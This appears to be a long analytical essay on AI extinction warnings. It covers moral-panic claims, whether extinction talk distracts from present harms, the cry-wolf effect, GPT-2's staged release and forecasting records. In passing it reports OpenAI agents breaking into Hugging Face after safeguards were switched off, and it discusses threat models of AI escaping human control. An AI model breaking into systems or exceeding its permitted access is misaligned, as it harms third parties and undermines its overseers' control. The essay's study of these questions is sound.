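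Luccioni and LaCroix's advice to say which system one means is good, and Coxon and Hubinger would have avoided some confusion by following it from the start. Their history is less convincing. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, and MIRI's staff had been giving the warning even earlier. Executives took up an alarm that outsiders had raised, and many of those outsiders now want to shut the executives' companies down. Luccioni and LaCroix also define a moral panic as outrage far beyond the objective harm, and they call the feared machine fictional. Together these statements imply that this is a panic, but the second is what they need to show. OpenAI's agents did break into another company, and whoever was to blame, that makes it hard to treat the whole danger as a projection.

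Public anger about AI is mostly about issues such as electricity, water, jobs and copyright. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protests over these issues, none of them led by a chief executive, and consider many of the grievances justified.

The reaction to AI in the literary world comes closer to Cohen's original pattern. Amateur detectives hunt for authors who secretly use AI, and some of the accused have lost book deals or jobs. Suspicion has fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite writers, and some software meant to detect machine writing is biased against non-native speakers. The accused are a suitable enemy with little power, and the harm is already visible. But the accusers are worried about authorship and honesty, and those concerns don't depend on a belief in superintelligence.

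### Choosing what to compare AI with

Alexander calls the claim that people wrongly feared coffee and are therefore wrong to fear AI the "coffeepocalypse argument", and he has trouble believing that intelligent people mean it. He replies that other warnings came true. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming, so anyone who uses history as a rule of thumb must first show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. As far as he knows, nobody has. A single hand-picked example is almost no evidence, because everybody already knew that at least one false alarm had occurred.

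Alexander noticed that his own side does the same thing. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms less than a day before Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This story is no more informative than the one about coffee, because it proves only that an expert can be wrong about what is possible.

A bolder defence of earlier doomers is that many of them predicted the future correctly. Socrates is supposed to have complained that writing would weaken memory, and few people now can recite an epic. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Later generations judged that the benefits outweighed the losses, and on the whole they were probably right, although they had grown up with the benefits and never knew what they had lost. "People always worry and it always turns out fine" is therefore a poor summary of history. It is also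 little help in assessing the risk of extinction, because no later generation would be alive to judge the outcome.

The harder problem is deciding which past cases belong in the comparison. Statisticians can estimate the chance of something that has never happened using a rule from the French mathematician Laplace. They add one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divide the first total by the second. If the comparison includes all important technologies, and there have been 1,000 of them, none of which wiped out humanity, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 percent.

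A narrower class would contain only technologies that some of the experts closest to them thought might kill everyone or nearly everyone. Nuclear weapons, engineered germs and self-replicating nanomachines would make three. None has done it so far, so the same rule gives 1 in 5, or 20 percent. Neither class contains a disaster, yet the second estimate is 200 times the first. Someone else might compare AI to the arrival of a cleverer species. At least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive when ours appeared, and all have died out, so Laplace's rule gives 5 in 6, or 83 percent.

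None of these numbers deserves much trust. The first class is padded with inventions such as bicycles and zips. The second has only three members, one of which was never built, so its 20 percent mostly reflects ignorance. The third depends on species picked by someone who already knew their fate, and scientists still disagree about why they disappeared. Choosing between the classes means deciding whether AI is more like a zip, a bomb or a rival species. The outside view therefore still requires an inside-view judgment about what AI systems can do, what they will try to do and whether people can stop them.

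The long record of failed prophecies is also a biased sample, because nobody would be left to record the complete destruction of civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay from April 2026, describes a series of predictions since the First World War that technology was about to destroy civilisation, none of which has come true. Some may have failed because people acted on the warnings, as they did before Y2K. Palladium notes that fear of another war helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty that limited warships. Neither prevented the Second World War. Since 1945, fear of nuclear war has also produced treaties and hotlines, and historians cannot say how much these have helped to prevent one.

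The record is still good evidence against being confident of AI doom mainly because sincere and clever people believe in it. Ehrlich was an able and sincere scientist, and many educated people agreed with him, but his forecast failed badly.

History is a better guide to remedies than to the odds of disaster. Phasing out CFCs cost little, and governments could have reversed it if Molina and Rowland had been wrong. Forced sterilisation was cruel whether or not a famine was coming, and surgeons often could not undo it. People in 1975 could see that difference without knowing whether Ehrlich was right, and a government that is unsure about extinction today can compare AI proposals in the same way.

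## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial is perhaps the best-known version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editors had overlooked the consequences of being wrong, which are far worse if the danger they want to set aside turns out to be real.

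The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the charge more specific in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. They worried mainly that AI companies publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender was still making the charge in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies were in effect saying "look over here".

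Critics disagree about whether anyone intends the distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the industry does. He contrasts AI companies, which flood the debate with possible future risks, with cigarette companies, which answered bad news in the 1950s by calling for more research. Philip Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that such claims can create a smokescreen for fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, whether or not anyone means them to.

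Most people who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms don't explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers including Lajoie and Sridhar, is an exception. It argues that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. This might affect what individuals worry about, what newspapers and legislatures discuss, or where money and researchers go. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a voter can worry about two risks at once more easily than a foundation can fund both with the same money.

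### Substitutes or complements

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

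Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. Executives also dominate policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

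These are good arguments against treating the distraction as proven, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't happen, because for some of the effects Swoboda and colleagues say only that nobody has shown a causal link. Distraction could also occur without any of the four effects, for example if an editor with one reporter on AI sent that reporter to interview Coxon instead of a worker whose wages an algorithm had cut. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

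In the rival model, worries about AI are complements. Two goods are complements if buying more of one leads people to buy more of the other, like printers and ink, and substitutes if it leads them to buy less, like butter and margarine. A reader alarmed by Coxon may start following AI news and learn about deepfakes. The same remedies may also serve both concerns. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time in August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued that fixing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. A law requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face, would be an example.

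Experts' worries don't divide neatly into present harms and extinction either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, followed by concentration of power and disinformation. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality.

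Some remedies do compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may matter a great deal for present harms but do nothing about extinction. Newsom said he vetoed the catastrophic risk bill partly because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might do as much damage.

The two models are easier to test if one separates the share of attention from the amount. Suppose that extinction takes up 10 percent of all discussion of AI and present harms take up the other 90, and that after a famous resignation the split is 30 to 70. Present harms now have a smaller share, but if total discussion has grown by more than about 29 percent, they get more attention than before. So showing that extinction takes up a larger share of the discussion is not enough to show that other topics get less attention.

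Even if warnings about extinction draw attention from present harms, whether they are a mistake depends on how great the danger is. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found that prominent optimists and pessimists about extinction differ mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and much less over values. If they agreed about the odds of extinction, they would probably also agree about most of the dispute over distraction.

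### What individuals worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part only once. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses and methods. They used the online platform Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21; and 4,800 Americans on June 13.

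In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

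The extinction headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, this belief rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, the belief also rose by 0.31 points on a ten-point version of the question, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

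Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Participants' belief that AI could cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer significant after adjustment. In the third experiment, participants in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and that present harms were more likely.

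In one awkward result from the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. The adjusted P value was 0.051. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. Still, the result missed the threshold by only 0.001 and deserves attention. An obvious explanation is that a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction.

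The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, finding instead a rise of 0.11 points that is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The published P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a true drop of 0.42. But the two experiments differed. Half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated a single present harm, whereas those in the third rated several. The drop may have been a fluke, or it may occur only with some harms or some people.

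The experiments also had limits that a larger sample would not fix. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from seeing weeks of news about Coxon. The control group read nothing, so the comparison could not show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about fraud. Participants could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them.

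The last point matters most, because worry and attention don't always change together. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more worried about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less. If people respond to AI risks in the same way, Hoes and Gilardi could be right about worry, and those who say attention is finite could also be right. But most people see the virus and the climate as separate subjects, and two risks from the same technology may compete less for attention.

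Internet searches are a rough measure of attention. In 2023 Grunewald, a researcher whose work Swoboda and colleagues rely on, compared Google searches before, during and after that spring's wave of extinction news. Searches for most present harms and for the people who campaign against them held steady or rose. Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. Extinction news seemed to reduce searches about copyright by about 0.3 standard deviations and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, called the evidence weak because something else could have affected several of these searches at once.

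Extinction headlines probably don't make people less concerned about present harms, at least when people see only a few. They might still take up time that people would have spent reading about those harms, and the search data are only weak evidence against this.

### What newspapers and legislatures discuss

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for criticising AI hype, announced that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had held up no better for policy than for individuals, because campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious, accepting that the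 experiments count against distraction in individuals but regarding its effects on public agendas, funding and regulation as unsettled.

Press coverage focused mainly on present harms in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzes 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o to identify these effects, and each article could fall into several categories. In the United States, 37 percent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31 percent covered malicious use, and 20 percent covered discrimination and toxic content.

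Another 20 percent of the American articles covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category included both extinction and chatbots with weak guardrails, so extinction alone accounted for less than 20 percent. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about guardrails, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction. Right-leaning outlets also covered social and economic harm less often, in 26 percent of articles compared with 37 percent in left-leaning outlets. This gap is consistent with talk of extinction distracting from present harms, but conservative editors may simply have already been less interested in inequality. The sample leaves out much of the prestige press because the researchers could not retrieve articles behind paywalls.

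In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12,924 articles from the same period, including about 4,000 on other subjects for comparison, and asked language models for the moral of each story. The morals that set North American coverage of AI apart from coverage in China, India and the Middle East included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which seem closer to Bender and Hanna's concerns than to Bostrom's. North American coverage of AI was more negative than coverage elsewhere, but mostly because North American news is negative in general. The models rated 33 percent of North American AI stories as negative, compared with 41 percent of North American stories on other subjects.

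Extinction gets more attention in long conversations. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which is popular in the technology industry. Of these, 209 were about existential risk, more than were about jobs (120) or human relationships (98), but still only about a tenth of the total.

Neither study of the press covers September 2026, when the balance may well have changed. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) complains that almost every news site and cable show had covered the story, and that the warnings distracted from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD paper that found coverage of deepfakes, child safety, fraud and disruption to jobs had grown over a longer period. Both could be accurate if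 total coverage of AI has grown enough.

Some of September's critics used the extinction story to bring readers to AI's present harms, even while complaining that it draws attention away from them. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) starts from the possibility of catastrophe and moves on to the damage AI is doing in health care, education and war. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that constant attention to doomsday has made AI's present harms worse, but his post responded to a CNN interview about doomsday. These articles don't prove that present harms gained readers overall.

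Counting articles can't reveal distraction within a single story. Ball shares Luccioni and LaCroix's objection to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. An article that omitted this would still count as coverage of a present harm. The criticism is fair, but a reporter could mention both the negligence and the danger in the same paragraph.

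Governments have mostly dealt with both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a few months after that spring's extinction warnings, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts legislators, called the order "quite comprehensive". Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction, ending its protections against bias along with the rest.

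International summits give the hypothesis more support. At Britain's November 2023 summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. By the Paris summit of February 2025, however, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

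In 2025 legislators passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In May, Congress made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. In the autumn, California enacted one law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe and another that requires safeguards on companion chatbots. Lawmakers may still have given one subject less time than it deserved, but it is hard to name a bill on present harms that failed by the end of 2025 because they were busy with extinction.

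The period since Coxon's resignation offers a harder test of the hypothesis. Politicians "have fallen over each other" to propose laws on AI research, according to the Los Angeles Times, and committees have a limited number of days for hearings. A researcher could list the bills on fraud, deepfakes and workplace software that were pending on September 8, 2026, and check whether they then moved more slowly than similar bills had in earlier sessions.

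### Where money and researchers go

Any trade-off is most likely to appear in funding, since a grant to one organisation can't also go to another. Grunewald looked at two large American funders of work on present harms, the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work.

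Foundations plan grants months in advance, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the warnings. But the growth continued in October 2025, when ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, jobs, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, compared with a rough estimate of $180 million in funding for AI safety in 2024. The categories overlap, and neither figure includes what companies spend.

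These figures make it unlikely that talk of extinction has starved organisations working on present harms of funding, though they might have received even more without it. The main donors to AI safety came out of effective altruism, and before they took up AI they gave heavily to causes such as fighting malaria and improving the welfare of farm animals. If AI safety drew money away from other work, it more likely came from those causes than from research on biased hiring software.

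The best count of researchers' work on each topic comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which covers twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. The similar totals suggest that work on present harms has not collapsed, although "safety" here includes a good deal of ordinary engineering unrelated to extinction. Safety and ethics papers together made up only about 6 percent of the 102,329 papers at these conferences, so safety research could have grown a great deal by recruiting from the rest of the field, without taking anyone from ethics.

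The study cites the distraction argument as one reason the two camps keep apart. It found that 83 percent of collaborations were within one camp or the other. But 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers in the sample had done some work that touched on both subjects, so many evidently take up both even if they seldom work with colleagues from the other camp.

The clearest sign of diversion is that some people have openly tried to cause it, as 80,000 Hours did when it advised that AI ethics was the less neglected career. Some of its readers presumably followed the advice, but nobody knows how many would otherwise have worked on present harms rather than in finance, medicine or making language models more powerful. MATS and similar training programmes could find out fairly cheaply by asking applicants for their second choice of career, then checking a few years later what rejected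 applicants had done.

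## False alarms and the credibility of later warnings

Warnings of extinction may also do damage years later. If no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility, and listeners may ignore the next warning, which could be about a real danger. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears that if people keep announcing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can match people at most mental work) is almost here, nobody will listen when it does arrive. He wants much more work on AI safety, so he sees the lost trust as a setback to his own cause.

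In Aesop's fable, villagers run to help a shepherd boy who cries wolf, but after two or three false alarms they stay home when a wolf comes. Birds do something similar. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played eight alarm calls in a row to magpies in Western Australia. When the birds had no other sign of danger, the share of time they spent on the lookout fell from 59 percent after the first call to 9 percent after the eighth. When they also had evidence of a snake, it fell from 72 percent to 56 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

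The magpies could check each call within seconds. Nobody can check a warning about superintelligence that quickly, so an audience must judge it by what they remember of earlier warnings and what they think of the people who gave them.

### What happens when tornado warnings fail

Much of the research on how people respond to false alarms concerns American tornado warnings. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms, and forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to compare one place with another.

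The largest effect appears in casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between places). But casualties are an indirect measure, because they don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

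*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports what people in 804 households said they had done, in telephone interviews held within about a month of 17 weather events. Each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio went with roughly 2 percent lower odds of taking any protective action. But people had little idea what the ratio was. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half the warnings in most of these areas were false. These ratings did not predict whether people took protective action. People seem unlikely to respond to a ratio they haven't noticed, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result. The response rate was also only 11 percent.

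A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect among 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Respondents thought that about 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true average in their counties was nearly 90 percent. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they had acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, and many reported relief and gratitude. However, what people say they would do may not match what they actually do. About 30 percent of respondents also lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false, so the study mostly compared high false alarm rates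 with even higher ones.

Research on other hazards is just as mixed. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Japan's Kyushu region, found that those who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of the American result. The effect was weaker among people who were pleased when a flood didn't arrive. In a University of Washington experiment, false alarms reduced compliance with weather warnings, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*. Lim and colleagues cite what appears to be the same work as evidence against the effect, because lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference. A small effect would be consistent with both readings.

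False alarms seem likely to cause a modest cry-wolf effect, but not a collapse in people's response to later warnings. Many people in the American Southeast still take shelter after years in which most of the warnings they heard were wrong.

They also know that tornadoes exist, and most have seen the damage, at least on television. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a false alarm about AI might reduce trust more. The reason for the mistake probably matters too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, while 35 percent described a warning with no good cause, and a few of those accused the forecasters of lying. People who suspect AI companies of warning for commercial reasons are already closer to the second view. UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, because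 this can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source.

### Which AI warnings can turn out false

Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". The passage doesn't name any of these predictions. This makes the charge hard to assess, because people who warn about AI make several kinds of statement, and only some of those statements could have been proven wrong by now.

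Anyone with access to an existing model can test a warning that it is dangerous. A conditional warning is about what will follow if something else happens. MIRI's claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone is conditional, so a year without disaster can't refute it while nobody has built one. People can score a dated forecast when its date arrives. The six months in the 2023 pause letter was the length of the pause it called for, not a predicted date for disaster.

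Critics usually cite the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. That would have been harmful, but far less serious than extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, and Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that the company did not claim to be confident that its concern was right.

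OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the episode, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". MIT Technology Review quotes Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, calling the staged release a useful experiment. But Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built a copy of GPT-2, thought that withholding it had done more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop anyone from copying it.

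The alarm over GPT-2 looks exaggerated as a warning about that model. Cohen's copy and then the full release in November gave people the chance to do harm, and GPT-2 is not remembered for any. The lack of misuse before November is weak evidence, because most people had only the smaller versions and because a warning that works can look like a false alarm, as the Y2K warnings did.

OpenAI also gave a conditional warning that has held up much better. In August 2019 it wrote that the problems with large models would grow over time, and in November it added that misuse would become more likely if the text became more reliable and coherent. Both things have since happened roughly as OpenAI described, with fluent phishing emails and machine-written filler among the results. Critics who cite GPT-2 usually mention only the earlier warning, while those who defend OpenAI's caution tend to mention the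 conditional one.

Predictions of disaster by a specific date are rarer than jokes about them suggest, but some have failed. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled that in 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, had guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. Yudkowsky expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. Neither technology had arrived by 2010. The prediction was about nanotechnology, and his judgement may have improved since then, but the error still counts against his judgement about the timing of catastrophe.

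Other forecasts are harder to score because they come with conditions. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that, without suitable safeguards, the AI systems he expected within two to three years carried a substantial risk of enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks. The three years ended without such an attack, but his forecast was about what the systems would be able to do. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to one of its models because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. Amodei's prediction may have been too gloomy, the safeguards may have helped, or few people may want to start an epidemic.

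The best-known forecasts, including *AI 2027* and Coxon's "end of the decade", are not due yet.

The models that companies withheld or restricted in 2026 are harder to judge than GPT-2. On June 12, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A restriction is a precaution, not a prediction that could turn out to be false. The return of Anthropic's models after 19 days would be evidence against the government's concern only if neither the models nor their safeguards had changed in the meantime.

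At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Most outsiders cannot test this warning about present models because they cannot use the models. Some critics call such announcements marketing. Independent testers could settle part of the question by trying the withheld models and publishing their findings, even without the dangerous details. The attack on Hugging Face in July shows that worries about unreleased models are not always imaginary, since OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out.

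### A five percent chance of wolf

Many people who warn about AI think catastrophe is unlikely but too likely to ignore. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells Aesop's fable to defend them. The boy cries that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist, though he had told them there probably wasn't one. On the third day they ignore his warning, and a wolf eats them.

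The boy is right that a single false alarm hardly counts against him, but repeated false alarms should count against a forecaster even if he gives probabilities. Suppose the villagers start out thinking it equally likely that his warnings come true 5 percent of the time, as he says, or only 1 percent of the time. After one false alarm, they should still give his figure a 49 percent chance of being right. After 20 separate false alarms, they should give it only a 30 percent chance.

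A commenter on the post pointed out that the boy might be warning of a standing risk, that a wolf could come on any evening, or he might shout whenever he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a wolf is in the village now. People soon ignore the shouting, as they ignore car alarms. Most warnings about superintelligence describe a standing risk, so repeating one every year doesn't produce a new false alarm each time. But a frightening post on X can sound much like the shouting, especially once other people have shortened it.

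Nobody seems to have measured whether past warnings about AI have reduced the response to new ones. Coxon's enormous audience in September 2026 is some evidence that the public was still listening, although view counts leave out people who had stopped paying attention. Researchers could test for the effect by describing the GPT-2 episode to half of a survey's respondents, then showing everyone the same warning from 2026. If the first half took the warning less seriously, that would show that earlier alarms can weaken later warnings, and the gap between the halves would give a rough idea of how much.

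### Todd's score for the forecasters

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected what company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have predicted progress fairly well.

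Forecasters underestimated AI by a wide margin. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had reached 94 percent. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November settled another. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

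Even *AI 2027*, which many readers took for science fiction, has been fairly close to what happened. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

Todd is not neutral, since he belongs to the community whose forecasts look good here and he chose which ones to discuss. But he included his own misses, and many of the numbers were on record before anyone knew the outcome. The results count against Marcus, who had called a forecast of the progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". In 2025 Marcus also thought predictions of AGI within two or three years were implausible, and he saw no sign of AI competing with human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. Anyone who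 dismissed the alarm in 2025 because the technology was feeble or had stalled needs a different reason to dismiss it now.

Todd's results are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The kind of disaster MIRI fears requires very capable AI, but also that the AI pursue harmful aims and that people fail to stop it. Suppose someone used to think there was a 50 percent chance of such capable AI by 2035, and a 10 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. They would have put the total risk at 5 percent. If progress since then raises the first figure to 90 percent, the total rises to 9 percent. For a sceptic who agrees on the first figure but puts the second at 0.1 percent, the total rises from 0.05 to 0.09 percent, which is still low enough to stay calm about. Both should be more worried than before, but the first person's estimate is still 100 times the sceptic's.

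Large gains in AI ability do not always have large effects right away. Todd found that AI became much better at mathematics and programming than most forecasters, including Todd, had predicted, but that they were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Catastrophe could lag behind ability in the same way, or it could arrive with little notice, because one system out of control might do harm before thousands of firms had adopted it. The record of the past 18 months does not show which is more likely.

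### Price's low bar

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, also co-wrote the earlier reply to *Nature*'s editorial against talk of doomsday. He accuses the journal's editors of dismissing an extreme risk without the expertise to rule it out.

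Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold. NASA officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its own engineers estimated the real risk at about 1 in 100.

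With eight billion lives at stake, Price wants a much stricter standard and suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident per ten million flights. He would treat that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is crude because the aviation figure applies to a single flight, and it isn't clear whether the equivalent in AI is one new model or the whole effort to build superintelligence.

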